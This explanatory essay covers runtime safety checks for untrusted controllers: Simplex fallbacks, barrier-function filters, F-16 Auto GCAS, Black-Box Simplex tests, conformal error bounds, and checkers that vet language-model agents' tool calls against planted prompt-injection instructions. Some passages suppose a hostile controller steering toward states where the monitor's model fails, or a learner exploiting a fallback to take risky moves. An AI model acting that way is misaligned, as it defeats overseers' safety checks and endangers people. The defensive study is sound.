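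### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so with d metres of clear road its state is recoverable when

d ≥ v²/10.

Fact 2 holds here because, while the car brakes, the clear road and the remaining braking distance both shrink by the distance it covers, so if there was enough road to stop before, there still is.

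The decision module compares three commands for the next half second, assuming that full braking follows.

| Command | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Total road needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | about 54.4 m |

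With 60 metres of clear road, all three commands pass. With 52 metres, accelerating fails. With 45 metres, only braking passes.

Coasting is the null action here, and with 45 metres of road it fails the safety test. Half a second of coasting would leave the car 35 metres from the obstacle, which is still an admissible state, so a module that checked only for a collision in the next half second would allow it. But the car would then need 40 metres to stop, and even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

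The calculation depends on an accurate braking figure. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from this speed. At 45 metres it will crash, although the decision module still classifies its state as recoverable. Engineers can always use the lower figure, but the module will then reject coasting below 60 metres instead of 50, even on a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest shrinking the recoverable set by a buffer and choosing a baseline controller that brings the machine back if a disturbance pushes it into the buffer.

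### Returning control

Under the rule above, the advanced controller regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable command, so the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose the car must not exceed 25 m/s, the baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the advanced controller always proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². If each command lasts half a second, an accepted command adds 1 m/s and a rejection takes off 2.5 m/s. The car speeds up from 22 to 25 m/s, brakes to 22.5, speeds up to 24.5 and brakes to 22. Its passengers feel full braking about every two seconds.

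Besides annoying passengers, such switching can wear out brakes and motors and interrupt other equipment, as Hobbs and colleagues note. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues add in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) that switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. The induction still holds for the model, but a model that assumes brakes respond instantly may poorly describe a car that keeps applying and releasing them.

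In Mehmood and colleagues' design, the baseline controller returns control only when the system could stay safe through several steps of the worst possible commands. For example, if a car must be able to accelerate for five steps without exceeding the speed limit, the baseline controller keeps braking until the car slows to 20 metres per second. As a result, the car brakes half as often, but for twice as long each time.

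Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the baseline controller keeps control after every switch. Some systems instead wait for a particular event, such as a human operator's approval, before returning control to the advanced controller. This is sensible when the advanced controller may be faulty, because the fault can persist after the system reaches a safe state.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

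A decision module can select the safe command closest to the proposed one, rather than only choosing between the proposed command and the baseline controller's. At the 25 metres per second limit, such a filter would reduce the requested acceleration to zero, and the car would hold its speed without jolts.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

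rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the command that the advanced controller wanted.

For the braking car, h can be the spare road, d − v²/10. If the car accelerates at u, with negative values for braking, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/5. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

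u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

The table compares this filter with the simple switch for a car travelling at 20 metres per second when the advanced controller proposes coasting. The filter's figures are for brakes that it can adjust continuously.

| Clear road | Spare road h | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | coast | coast |
| 55 m | 15 m | coast | brake at 1.25 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | coast | brake at 2.5 m/s² |
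| 45 m | 5 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter brakes more gently but starts earlier. It makes the smallest change that its condition allows, and between 50 and 60 metres that condition is stricter than the switch's rule. A steeper α would make the filter brake later and harder. With α(h) = 2h, for example, the filter wouldn't interfere until the clear road fell below 50 metres.

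A filter takes more work to justify than a baseline controller, because engineers need a suitable h and a proof that the machine can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. The proof is simple for the car, because full braking always satisfies the condition. For machines with many moving parts, Hobbs and colleagues report that methods for calculating safe sets scale badly and often produce sets much smaller than necessary. The fallback is also harder to examine, because a baseline controller gives one default action for each observation, while the filter's substitute also depends on the proposal.

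Mehmood and colleagues use barrier functions for groups of robots, where a safe distance depends on what both members of a pair do. Their method allows each robot half of the safe change in distance, so if the gap between two robots may safely shrink by 2 metres in the next step, each may close it by 1 metre. The robots don't need to negotiate, but the rule forbids some safe combinations, such as one robot closing the gap by 1.5 metres while the other stands still. They prove that the whole group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every robot follows the method. The proof doesn't cover a robot that ignores the method or a person who walks among the robots.

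### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a fallback of this kind. The human pilot is the advanced controller, and the fallback is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is meant to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes usually happen because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to them.

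The system combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow after rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When that path would meet the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. The system therefore tests during flight whether its fallback would still work, instead of looking up a precomputed recoverable set.

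Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A failed navigation unit might otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

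"Do not interfere" ranks so high because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and the system could then not prevent any crashes. In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The designers used the results to set a 1.5-second criterion, under which an intervention counts as a nuisance if the system could have waited more than 1.5 seconds longer and still just missed the ground. In the Arizona dive, 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,300 feet of height.

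Giving the pilot full authority also has a drawback. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog on early flight tests in which pilots could always override the recovery. A 0.3-second override in the wrong direction lost hundreds of feet of height. The final requirements still allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery. A proof about a baseline controller doesn't apply during an override, because it assumes that the controller's commands reach the machine.

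### What the flight record shows

By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science reports two in which the pilots had passed out and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

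Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the system's design goal as preventing up to 98% of historical incidents. Official accounts often say that it prevents 98% of these crashes, but the figure isn't a success rate measured in service.

The rate of unwanted interventions is harder to establish. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't report how many unnecessary pull-ups occur per thousand flying hours. The 1.5-second criterion defines a nuisance but doesn't measure how often one happens. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests, but the testers were trying to trigger the system, so we can't use that figure to estimate the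 rate in ordinary flying.

The record is good evidence that a simple fallback can rescue a machine from a controller that nobody could verify. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because fighter pilots are skilled and rarely need rescuing, and the terrain is mapped and doesn't move. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. A learning system trained alongside a fallback could acquire a similar habit if it were rewarded for risky moves and the fallback removed the penalty.

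The services still trust Auto GCAS enough to extend it. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing upgrades to the F-16 version. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will begin fitting it to two of its aircraft types.

### A delivery robot with a learned controller

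Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex with an advanced controller that was a neural network trained on recorded examples of driving. Their robot delivers parcels along pavements two metres wide, so it must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The baseline controller steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and never exceeds 0.5 metres per second.

The researchers simulated the baseline controller from 11,907 starting positions, on 100 random paths each, to estimate where it could recover. Within the region they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. It can move 0.05 metres between decisions, so they set the switching threshold at 0.631 metres. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time.

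They then ran each controller 30 times on a simulated track with square corners. One was a learned controller whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe.

| Controller | Furthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Poorly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Poorly trained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
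| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit alone | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

Both networks exceeded the 1-metre limit on their own but stayed within it under Simplex. Even under Simplex, though, the robot reached 0.936 metres, well beyond the analysis's predicted worst case of 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the track's sharp corners, which their random paths hadn't covered. The recoverable set was therefore wrong for this track, and the robot met the limit only because the limit was well above the predicted worst case. Even a large number of simulations doesn't prove that the baseline controller can recover from every state in a region.

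With Simplex, the fully trained network was also only 0.002 metres per second faster than the baseline controller alone. The dwell time probably explains much of this. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres during the 12.45-second dwell time, and the straight sections are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. After a switch at one corner, the robot has almost reached the next before the network can take over again. On a gently curving track, where the decision module hardly had to intervene, the same combination averaged 0.543 metres per second, compared with 0.498 for the baseline.

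Regulated Pure Pursuit, a conventional controller, was nearly twice as fast as either Simplex combination on the square track and stayed within the limit. Jäger and colleagues chose a simpler, related controller as their baseline because they could rely on a published stability analysis. They conclude that an advanced controller can improve performance only within what the baseline can make safe.

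### Safe actions are not ranked

The recoverability test and the comparison criterion of tiling agents protect against different mistakes. The comparison criterion became easier to pass once the agent had left the door open, but under the recoverability test, a bad situation never makes a dangerous command acceptable by comparison. If the designers count a broken vase as inadmissible and the fallback can't close the door, the agent isn't allowed to open it.

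The test requires only a model of the machine and a list of constraints. Because it uses no utility function or probabilities, it doesn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones. With 60 metres of clear road, braking, coasting and accelerating all pass. The baseline controller's own command passes in every recoverable state, so a car that brakes to a stop and never moves again counts as safe. A car that takes its passenger to the wrong city also counts as safe. An untrusted advanced controller may issue the least useful safe command every time, and the decision module will accept it.

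A command can also do harm that the model leaves out. If the state consists of position and speed, leaking the passenger's address doesn't affect whether the car can stop, so the module won't reject a command for doing so. A correct definition of EU would count the leak as a loss, but defining EU to cover everything people care about is much harder than specifying a braking distance.

Designers can use both tests, accepting a command only if it leads to a recoverable state and has at least as much expected utility as the baseline controller's command. At 60 metres, the second test could reject needless braking if the baseline would have kept driving. If the baseline always brakes, the second test will accept needless braking, because it has the same expected utility as the baseline's command.

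## Checking the fallback while the system runs

Engineers can fairly easily prove that a controller that only brakes will keep a car safe, but such a proof is much harder when fifteen aircraft are heading for the same point or when the baseline controller is a neural network. In those cases, they can check individual plans instead of proving anything about the controller. The agent always holds one backup plan that its verifier has approved from the current state, and it accepts a new action only if the verifier approves a new backup plan from the state that action leads to.

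*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a full design of this kind for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines that software controls. Engineers don't have to verify the advanced controller or the baseline controller, and both may be wrong. They need to trust only the decision module and its model of the machine.

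### One decision, step by step

The decision module stores a plan, which is a list of commands. When only one command is left, the module repeats it forever. A plan is permanently safe from a given state if every state it leads to is admissible, whatever disturbances occur within the model's limits.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with that command and continues with commands of its own.
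3. The decision module uses its model to work out where the plan leads. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the stored plan.
5. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the list.

In one example, a car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. It starts with 60 metres of clear road and a stored plan to brake until it stops. Its advanced controller always proposes coasting.

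| Time | Speed | Clear road | New plan | Result | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 60 m | coast, then brake (needs 50 m) | accepted | coast |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 50 m | none, because the baseline controller has frozen | stored plan kept | brake |
| 1 s | 17.5 m/s | 40.6 m | coast, then brake (needs 39.4 m) | accepted | coast |
| 1.5 s | 17.5 m/s | 31.9 m | coast, then brake (needs 39.4 m) | rejected | brake |

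At 0.5 seconds the car brakes, even though coasting would have been safe, because it received no plan showing that. A faulty baseline controller therefore makes the car less useful but not less safe.

The proof is still by induction, but it is about the stored plan instead of a precomputed recoverable set. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. The module can replace it only with another permanently safe plan. After the module sends the plan's first command, the rest of the plan is, by definition, permanently safe from the next state. So if the initial stored plan is permanently safe, the machine always has a permanently safe plan, whatever the two controllers do.

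A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which says that the advanced controller keeps full control when all its commands leave a safe plan available, the baseline controller finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe plan. Real components will not fully meet the last two conditions, so some unnecessary fallbacks are likely.

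### Tests with robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots start at rest on a circle of radius 10 and have to reach the opposite side. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other. The advanced controller steers the robots to their targets and the baseline controller steers them out of the circle. Both use numerical optimisation, which the researchers stopped early to make the controllers unsafe.

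With seven robots, the baseline controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and used the stored plan, which kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module used a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

In the second simulation, F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The baseline controller is a set of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers only two aircraft. In this simulation, each aircraft runs it against every other aircraft and follows the advice about the closest one. A separation below 500 feet counts as a near collision, and the decision module requires at least 1,500 feet.

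| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks were safe with four aircraft, but they took the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft closer to their intended straight lines. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In another test, with seven aircraft, the networks alone let aircraft come within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex avoided collisions with the required distance set at 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and changing that distance took no retraining.

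These results are good evidence that two unreliable controllers can share a reliable fallback. They provide little evidence about modelling errors, because the simulated aircraft obeyed the same model that the decision module used for its checks. A half-foot margin would not protect a real aircraft, which would have to rely on the gap between 1,500 and 500 feet.

### How a plan has to end

A computer can check only a finite number of steps, but a stored plan may have to last indefinitely. Suppose a plan keeps an aircraft safe for 30 seconds but leaves it heading for a mountain. The untrusted controllers may not supply a new plan in time. Each plan therefore has to end in a state that the machine can safely maintain indefinitely.

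*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) describes a general method in which a candidate path follows the desired route until a switching time and then takes a backup route. The backup route must reach a "backup set" within a fixed time, and a known controller can keep the machine in that set forever. The verifier therefore checks the path only until it reaches the set, which is enough to guarantee safety at all later times. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) allows the desired route to end in an unrecoverable state, because the machine leaves that route at the switching time.

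Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car stopping, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit as suitable ways for a fallback to end. Often the system can't stay in such a state forever. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, but circling gives people time to intervene.

The test for whether a fallback ends well needs its own proof. For the F-16s, the decision module checked that every aircraft had been flying nearly level for several seconds while all the distances between them grew. This test is sensible because if two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the distance between them can't start shrinking again once it has begun to grow.

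For the robots, the module checked that no two were heading along lines that cross, but this doesn't rule out every collision. Two robots moving towards each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass the check and still collide, because any distance under 1.7 units counts as a collision. The baseline controller steers robots outwards, so this case may never have come up. But the safety theorem is supposed to hold for any baseline controller, so the ending test has to rule this case out.

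An unchecked emergency stop doesn't give the same guarantee. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks possible trajectories and brakes if none passes. The braking itself doesn't have to pass the check, so although it may well be the best option left, nobody has established that the car can stop in time.

### What the proof leaves to the designers

The induction concerns a stored plan in a model. Before designers can conclude that the real machine is safe, they also have to justify several claims about the world:

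- The model describes how the machine and its surroundings behave.
- The sensors report the state accurately enough.
- The check finishes in time, or a valid plan covers the delay.
- No single fault disables both the main system and its fallback.
- The fallbacks of different agents, or of different parts of one agent, work together.

In the F-16 study, ACAS Xu assumes that an aircraft told to turn will do so at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A real F-16 has to roll first, so its heading changes late. Black-Box Simplex can tolerate this modeling error in the baseline controller because the decision module checks the resulting plan with a fuller model, but nothing catches an error in that fuller model.

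Designers can allow for small errors by checking a range of possible states instead of a single forecast. Mehmood and colleagues tried this with seven robots. On a laptop, each check took about 1.5 milliseconds when it allowed for sensor errors of up to 0.1 in position and velocity, and about 2 milliseconds when it allowed for small random pushes at every step.

The computation takes little compute, but the range of possible states grows quickly because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands and doesn't correct for errors. The robots' plans have twelve commands of 0.3 seconds each. Over those 3.6 seconds, a velocity error of 0.1 increases the position error from 0.1 to 0.46. Two robots could then be 0.92 closer than forecast, so their forecast separation would have to be about 2.6 to guarantee an actual separation of 1.7. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active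 Exploration* (2025) avoids this growth by including a controller that corrects the machine's course during the backup plan. The verifier checks a "tube" around the planned path, and the machine can't leave the tube while disturbances stay within their limits.

### What the sensors must detect

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) counts an action as viable only if it leaves the fallback feasible from the true state. A machine can detect that state only through its sensors, so a plan to stop before an obstacle is no use if the sensors miss it.

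Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which protects a driverless car when its neural network misses an obstacle. A separate safety layer scans the road with lasers and uses a simple geometric algorithm. Engineers have proved that this algorithm detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

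where k and b depend on the scanner and its settings. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The scanner is certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre tall from 40 metres away, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can safely drive at 20 m/s if it reacts at once. For an obstacle 0.6 metres tall, the detection distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 14 m/s. If an obstacle is low enough, the scanner isn't certain to detect it at any distance.

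The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone walking into the car's path. In March 2018, a driverless car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Perception Simplex doesn't need to classify obstacles, which would have helped even without the guarantee.

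### Checks that arrive late

If a check finishes late, Black-Box Simplex uses the stored plan, so a slow computer can't make the machine unsafe, but it can make the advanced controller almost irrelevant. The F-16 simulation runs 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. In that time, one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about 7 seconds of the nearly two minutes it takes to cross the circle. With a processor for each aircraft, the simulation could cover about 110 seconds.

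Some designs use backup plans that expire. In *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026), a robot that loses its certified solution continues with an earlier plan that is valid for a stated period. A slower, reliable solver must deliver a replacement before that period ends. Designers therefore have to prove that the solver will finish in time, as well as that its answer is correct.

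### Faults shared by the main system and the fallback

Some Simplex designs run the fallback on separate hardware so that a crash in the main system doesn't disable it. Less obviously, both can fail together if they rely on the same information, which is why safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using a neural network's outputs.

Under that rule, the safety layer in Perception Simplex may brake unnecessarily for an obstacle beside the car's lane, because it has no lane information of its own. Bansal and colleagues let it use the network's lane detection. It then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and doesn't respond to anything further away.

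The design allows the safety layer to use the network's lane information because the network's obstacle detector and lane detector don't use each other's outputs, so a missed obstacle doesn't corrupt the lane information. The safety layer can't use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as results from an earlier processing step, because one fault there could make both the network and the safety layer miss the same obstacle.

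The guarantee still covers a fault in obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees safety, but the new link increases the risk. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault passes into the safety layer. When both faults are present, the chance of unsafe driving is as follows.

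| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |

How often both faults occur together therefore matters a great deal. Bansal and colleagues take both outputs from one neural network that reads camera and laser data. Neither output depends on the other, but fog or an unfamiliar road could cause errors in both at once.

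### Measuring unnecessary fallbacks

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in a driving simulator. They recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, to simulate the network missing it. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane. A run ended if the car braked to a full stop.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in own lane | Runs completed, obstacle in next lane |
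|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

None of the cars hit the obstacle in the next lane, so every stop there was unnecessary. The lane link cut these stops from nine to three. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. The reduction in stops is a large improvement, but the test used only ten runs in one kind of scene, with no other traffic and lane detection assumed to be correct.

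A second link sends information the other way, from the safety layer to the network. Before overriding the network, the safety layer reports the obstacle that the network missed and lets the network propose a new action. The safety layer brakes only if that action also fails the check. The network in the first simulator couldn't accept such reports, so the researchers tried this link with a different planner in another simulator. The car got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers report no runs of that planner without the link, so it isn't clear how many of the 29 successes were due to the link.

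### Fallbacks that depend on each other

In the test with three F-16s, two came within 175 feet of each other even though all three were following a collision-avoidance system. Each aircraft responded to one neighbour at a time, and their responses weren't coordinated. Black-Box Simplex solved this by checking one joint plan for all the aircraft.

Storing a separate plan for each aircraft would bring the problem back. Suppose aircraft A and B both propose new plans, and A's new plan is safe if B follows its new one. If B's new plan fails its check, B returns to its old plan, and nobody has checked A's new plan against that. The aircraft have to switch plans together, or each plan has to be safe whether the others follow their old plans or their new ones.

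Distributed Simplex, the earlier design in which each robot has half the responsibility for keeping a safe distance, uses the second approach. Before continuing with its advanced controller, each robot considers the worst commands that it and its neighbours could give in the next step. Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 seconds. With the flocking rules alone, robots came too close several times before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With Distributed Simplex, no robots came too close, and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. Each robot spent an average of 2.47% of the time, or about 1.2 seconds, under its baseline controller.

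The guarantee also requires each robot to sense its neighbours accurately. In the flock, two robots approaching each other at full speed close the gap at 5 units per second and need 1.25 units to brake. They must stay 2 units apart, so they have to start braking when they are 3.25 units apart. Their sensors reach 4 units. If the range fell to 3, two robots could detect each other too late, even if both fallbacks worked as designed.

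Parts of a single machine can also depend on each other's fallbacks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a rover that visits a list of targets without a map. When the battery runs low, the mission planner's fallback is to return to the last power station. This works only if the navigation component gets the rover there on the remaining charge, which its advanced controller doesn't guarantee. The navigation component's own fallback is to retrace the rover's route, so the designers make both components switch to their fallbacks at the same time.

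Each component has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The navigation fallback guarantees that the way back uses at most (1 + ε) times as much energy as the way out, where ε allows for errors. The mission planner assumes this and sends the rover further only while the battery holds more than enough energy for one more planning period at full power, the turn, and the return from there. Otherwise the rover turns back. Engineers can then prove, without analysing the whole system at once, that the rover never runs out of power.

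In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07. Phan and colleagues had set ε to zero because the simulation had no errors. If the return had used 0.3% more energy, the rover would have stopped short of the station. The contracts were sound, but the value of ε came from the model, and a real rover on loose ground would need a larger one.

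### What remains if the model is wrong

Some guarantees don't depend on the physics. The untrusted controllers can't send the machine a command that the decision module hasn't checked, and if they crash, the machine still has a stored plan. The safety guarantee holds only while errors stay within the limits that the check allowed for.

New measurements help only up to a point. On a wet road, the decision module will measure a higher speed than it forecast and may stop accepting plans that begin with coasting. But Black-Box Simplex checks only new plans and assumes that the stored one is still safe. If the car is already too close to an obstacle, no new plan will pass the check, and the stored plan ends in a crash. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats incomplete models as unavoidable in open environments and proposes Simplex to handle what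 testing misses. Simplex can limit the harm from a learned controller's errors, but its decision module also needs an accurate model.

Conformal prediction bounds a model's forecast error with a chosen probability rather than with certainty. Engineers compare the model's forecasts with K test runs and record the largest error in each. They choose an acceptable failure probability γ and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. With 99 runs and γ at 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. The error in the next run then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − γ (*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, 2025). With fewer than 19 runs, the method gives no finite bound at the 5% level.

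If a model predicts that a car needs 40 metres to brake, and the bound on the prediction's error is 3 metres, the decision module can require 43 metres of clear road. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses such bounds to guarantee that a machine will stay safe with high probability over a finite period, even though engineers have only a learned model of it. At a 5% failure rate, the error would exceed the bound in about five of every hundred runs, though those runs would not necessarily all end in a crash.

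The method also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the test runs, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions. Tests in summer don't give a valid bound for icy roads. The advanced controller also affects these conditions, because it chooses which states the machine visits. A bound measured with one controller may therefore fail with its replacement, and a hostile controller could steer the machine towards states where the model is least accurate.

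## What language-model agents do when a check fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. In many recent systems, the model proposes each call and a separate checker, the verifier, decides whether it may run. The checker usually evaluates fixed rules itself rather than relying on a proof from the model, much as the decision module does in a Simplex system.

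Suppose an online shop's agent tries to send a £60 refund to a card that isn't on the customer's account, and the checker rejects the call. Designers have tried several ways of handling such a rejection.

| Response | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Block and continue | The shop pays no refund, and the agent goes on to its next step |
| End the task | The agent stops, and the customer's other requests go unanswered |
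| Ask the model to replan | The model learns that the card isn't on the account and proposes another call |
| Substitute a fixed action | The system refunds the card that paid for the order |
| Undo earlier steps | The system also reverses what the agent has already done, such as cancelling the order |
| Ask a person | A member of staff approves or refuses the call |

Many systems combine several of these responses. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the checker sends the model an explanation and lets it retry a set number of times. If the retries fail, it blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and gives them the full history. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) deals with tool calls that fail. The system retries if the error looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed steps before letting the model replan.

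### AgentSpec: a response for every rule

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing safety rules. Each rule specifies an event, some conditions to check and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the language model examine its plan and choose a corrective action. For example, one rule makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. Another stops a household robot when it is about to pour a liquid on anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet.

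The researchers tested the rules in three settings.

| Setting | Typical response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes and runs code | Ask a person | The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers, acting as the user, allowed 58 of them |
| Household robot | Stop | Hazardous tasks carried out fell to 0% in all ten categories, from as much as 79%. Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
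| Driverless car | Change the driving settings | The car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios |

These figures measure the combined effect of the check and the response to a failed check. The robot may have completed fewer safe tasks because the rules rejected harmless actions, or because one rejection ended a task that the robot could have finished another way. Wang and colleagues didn't try different responses with the same rules, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

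The driving rules show that the response to a failed check needs to be designed as carefully as the check itself. When a vehicle is within 10 metres, a handwritten rule sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. A rule written by a language model makes the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Both rules prevented the collisions in the test, but a sudden stop could cause a collision with the car behind.

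### VeriGuard: one check with five responses

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compares responses to a failed check. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns a written security request into a short Python program, called a policy, and a list of formal conditions. A program verifier then tries to prove that the policy meets the conditions, and the model revises the policy if the proof fails. While the agent runs, a language model extracts the policy's inputs from each proposed action, and the policy accepts or rejects the action.

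The proof therefore covers the policy's code, but it doesn't establish that the conditions match what the user wanted or that the model extracted the right inputs. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to check the conditions by hand.

The responses were tested on tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the agent's prompt, tool results or memory. Every test used the same language model and the same check.

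| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
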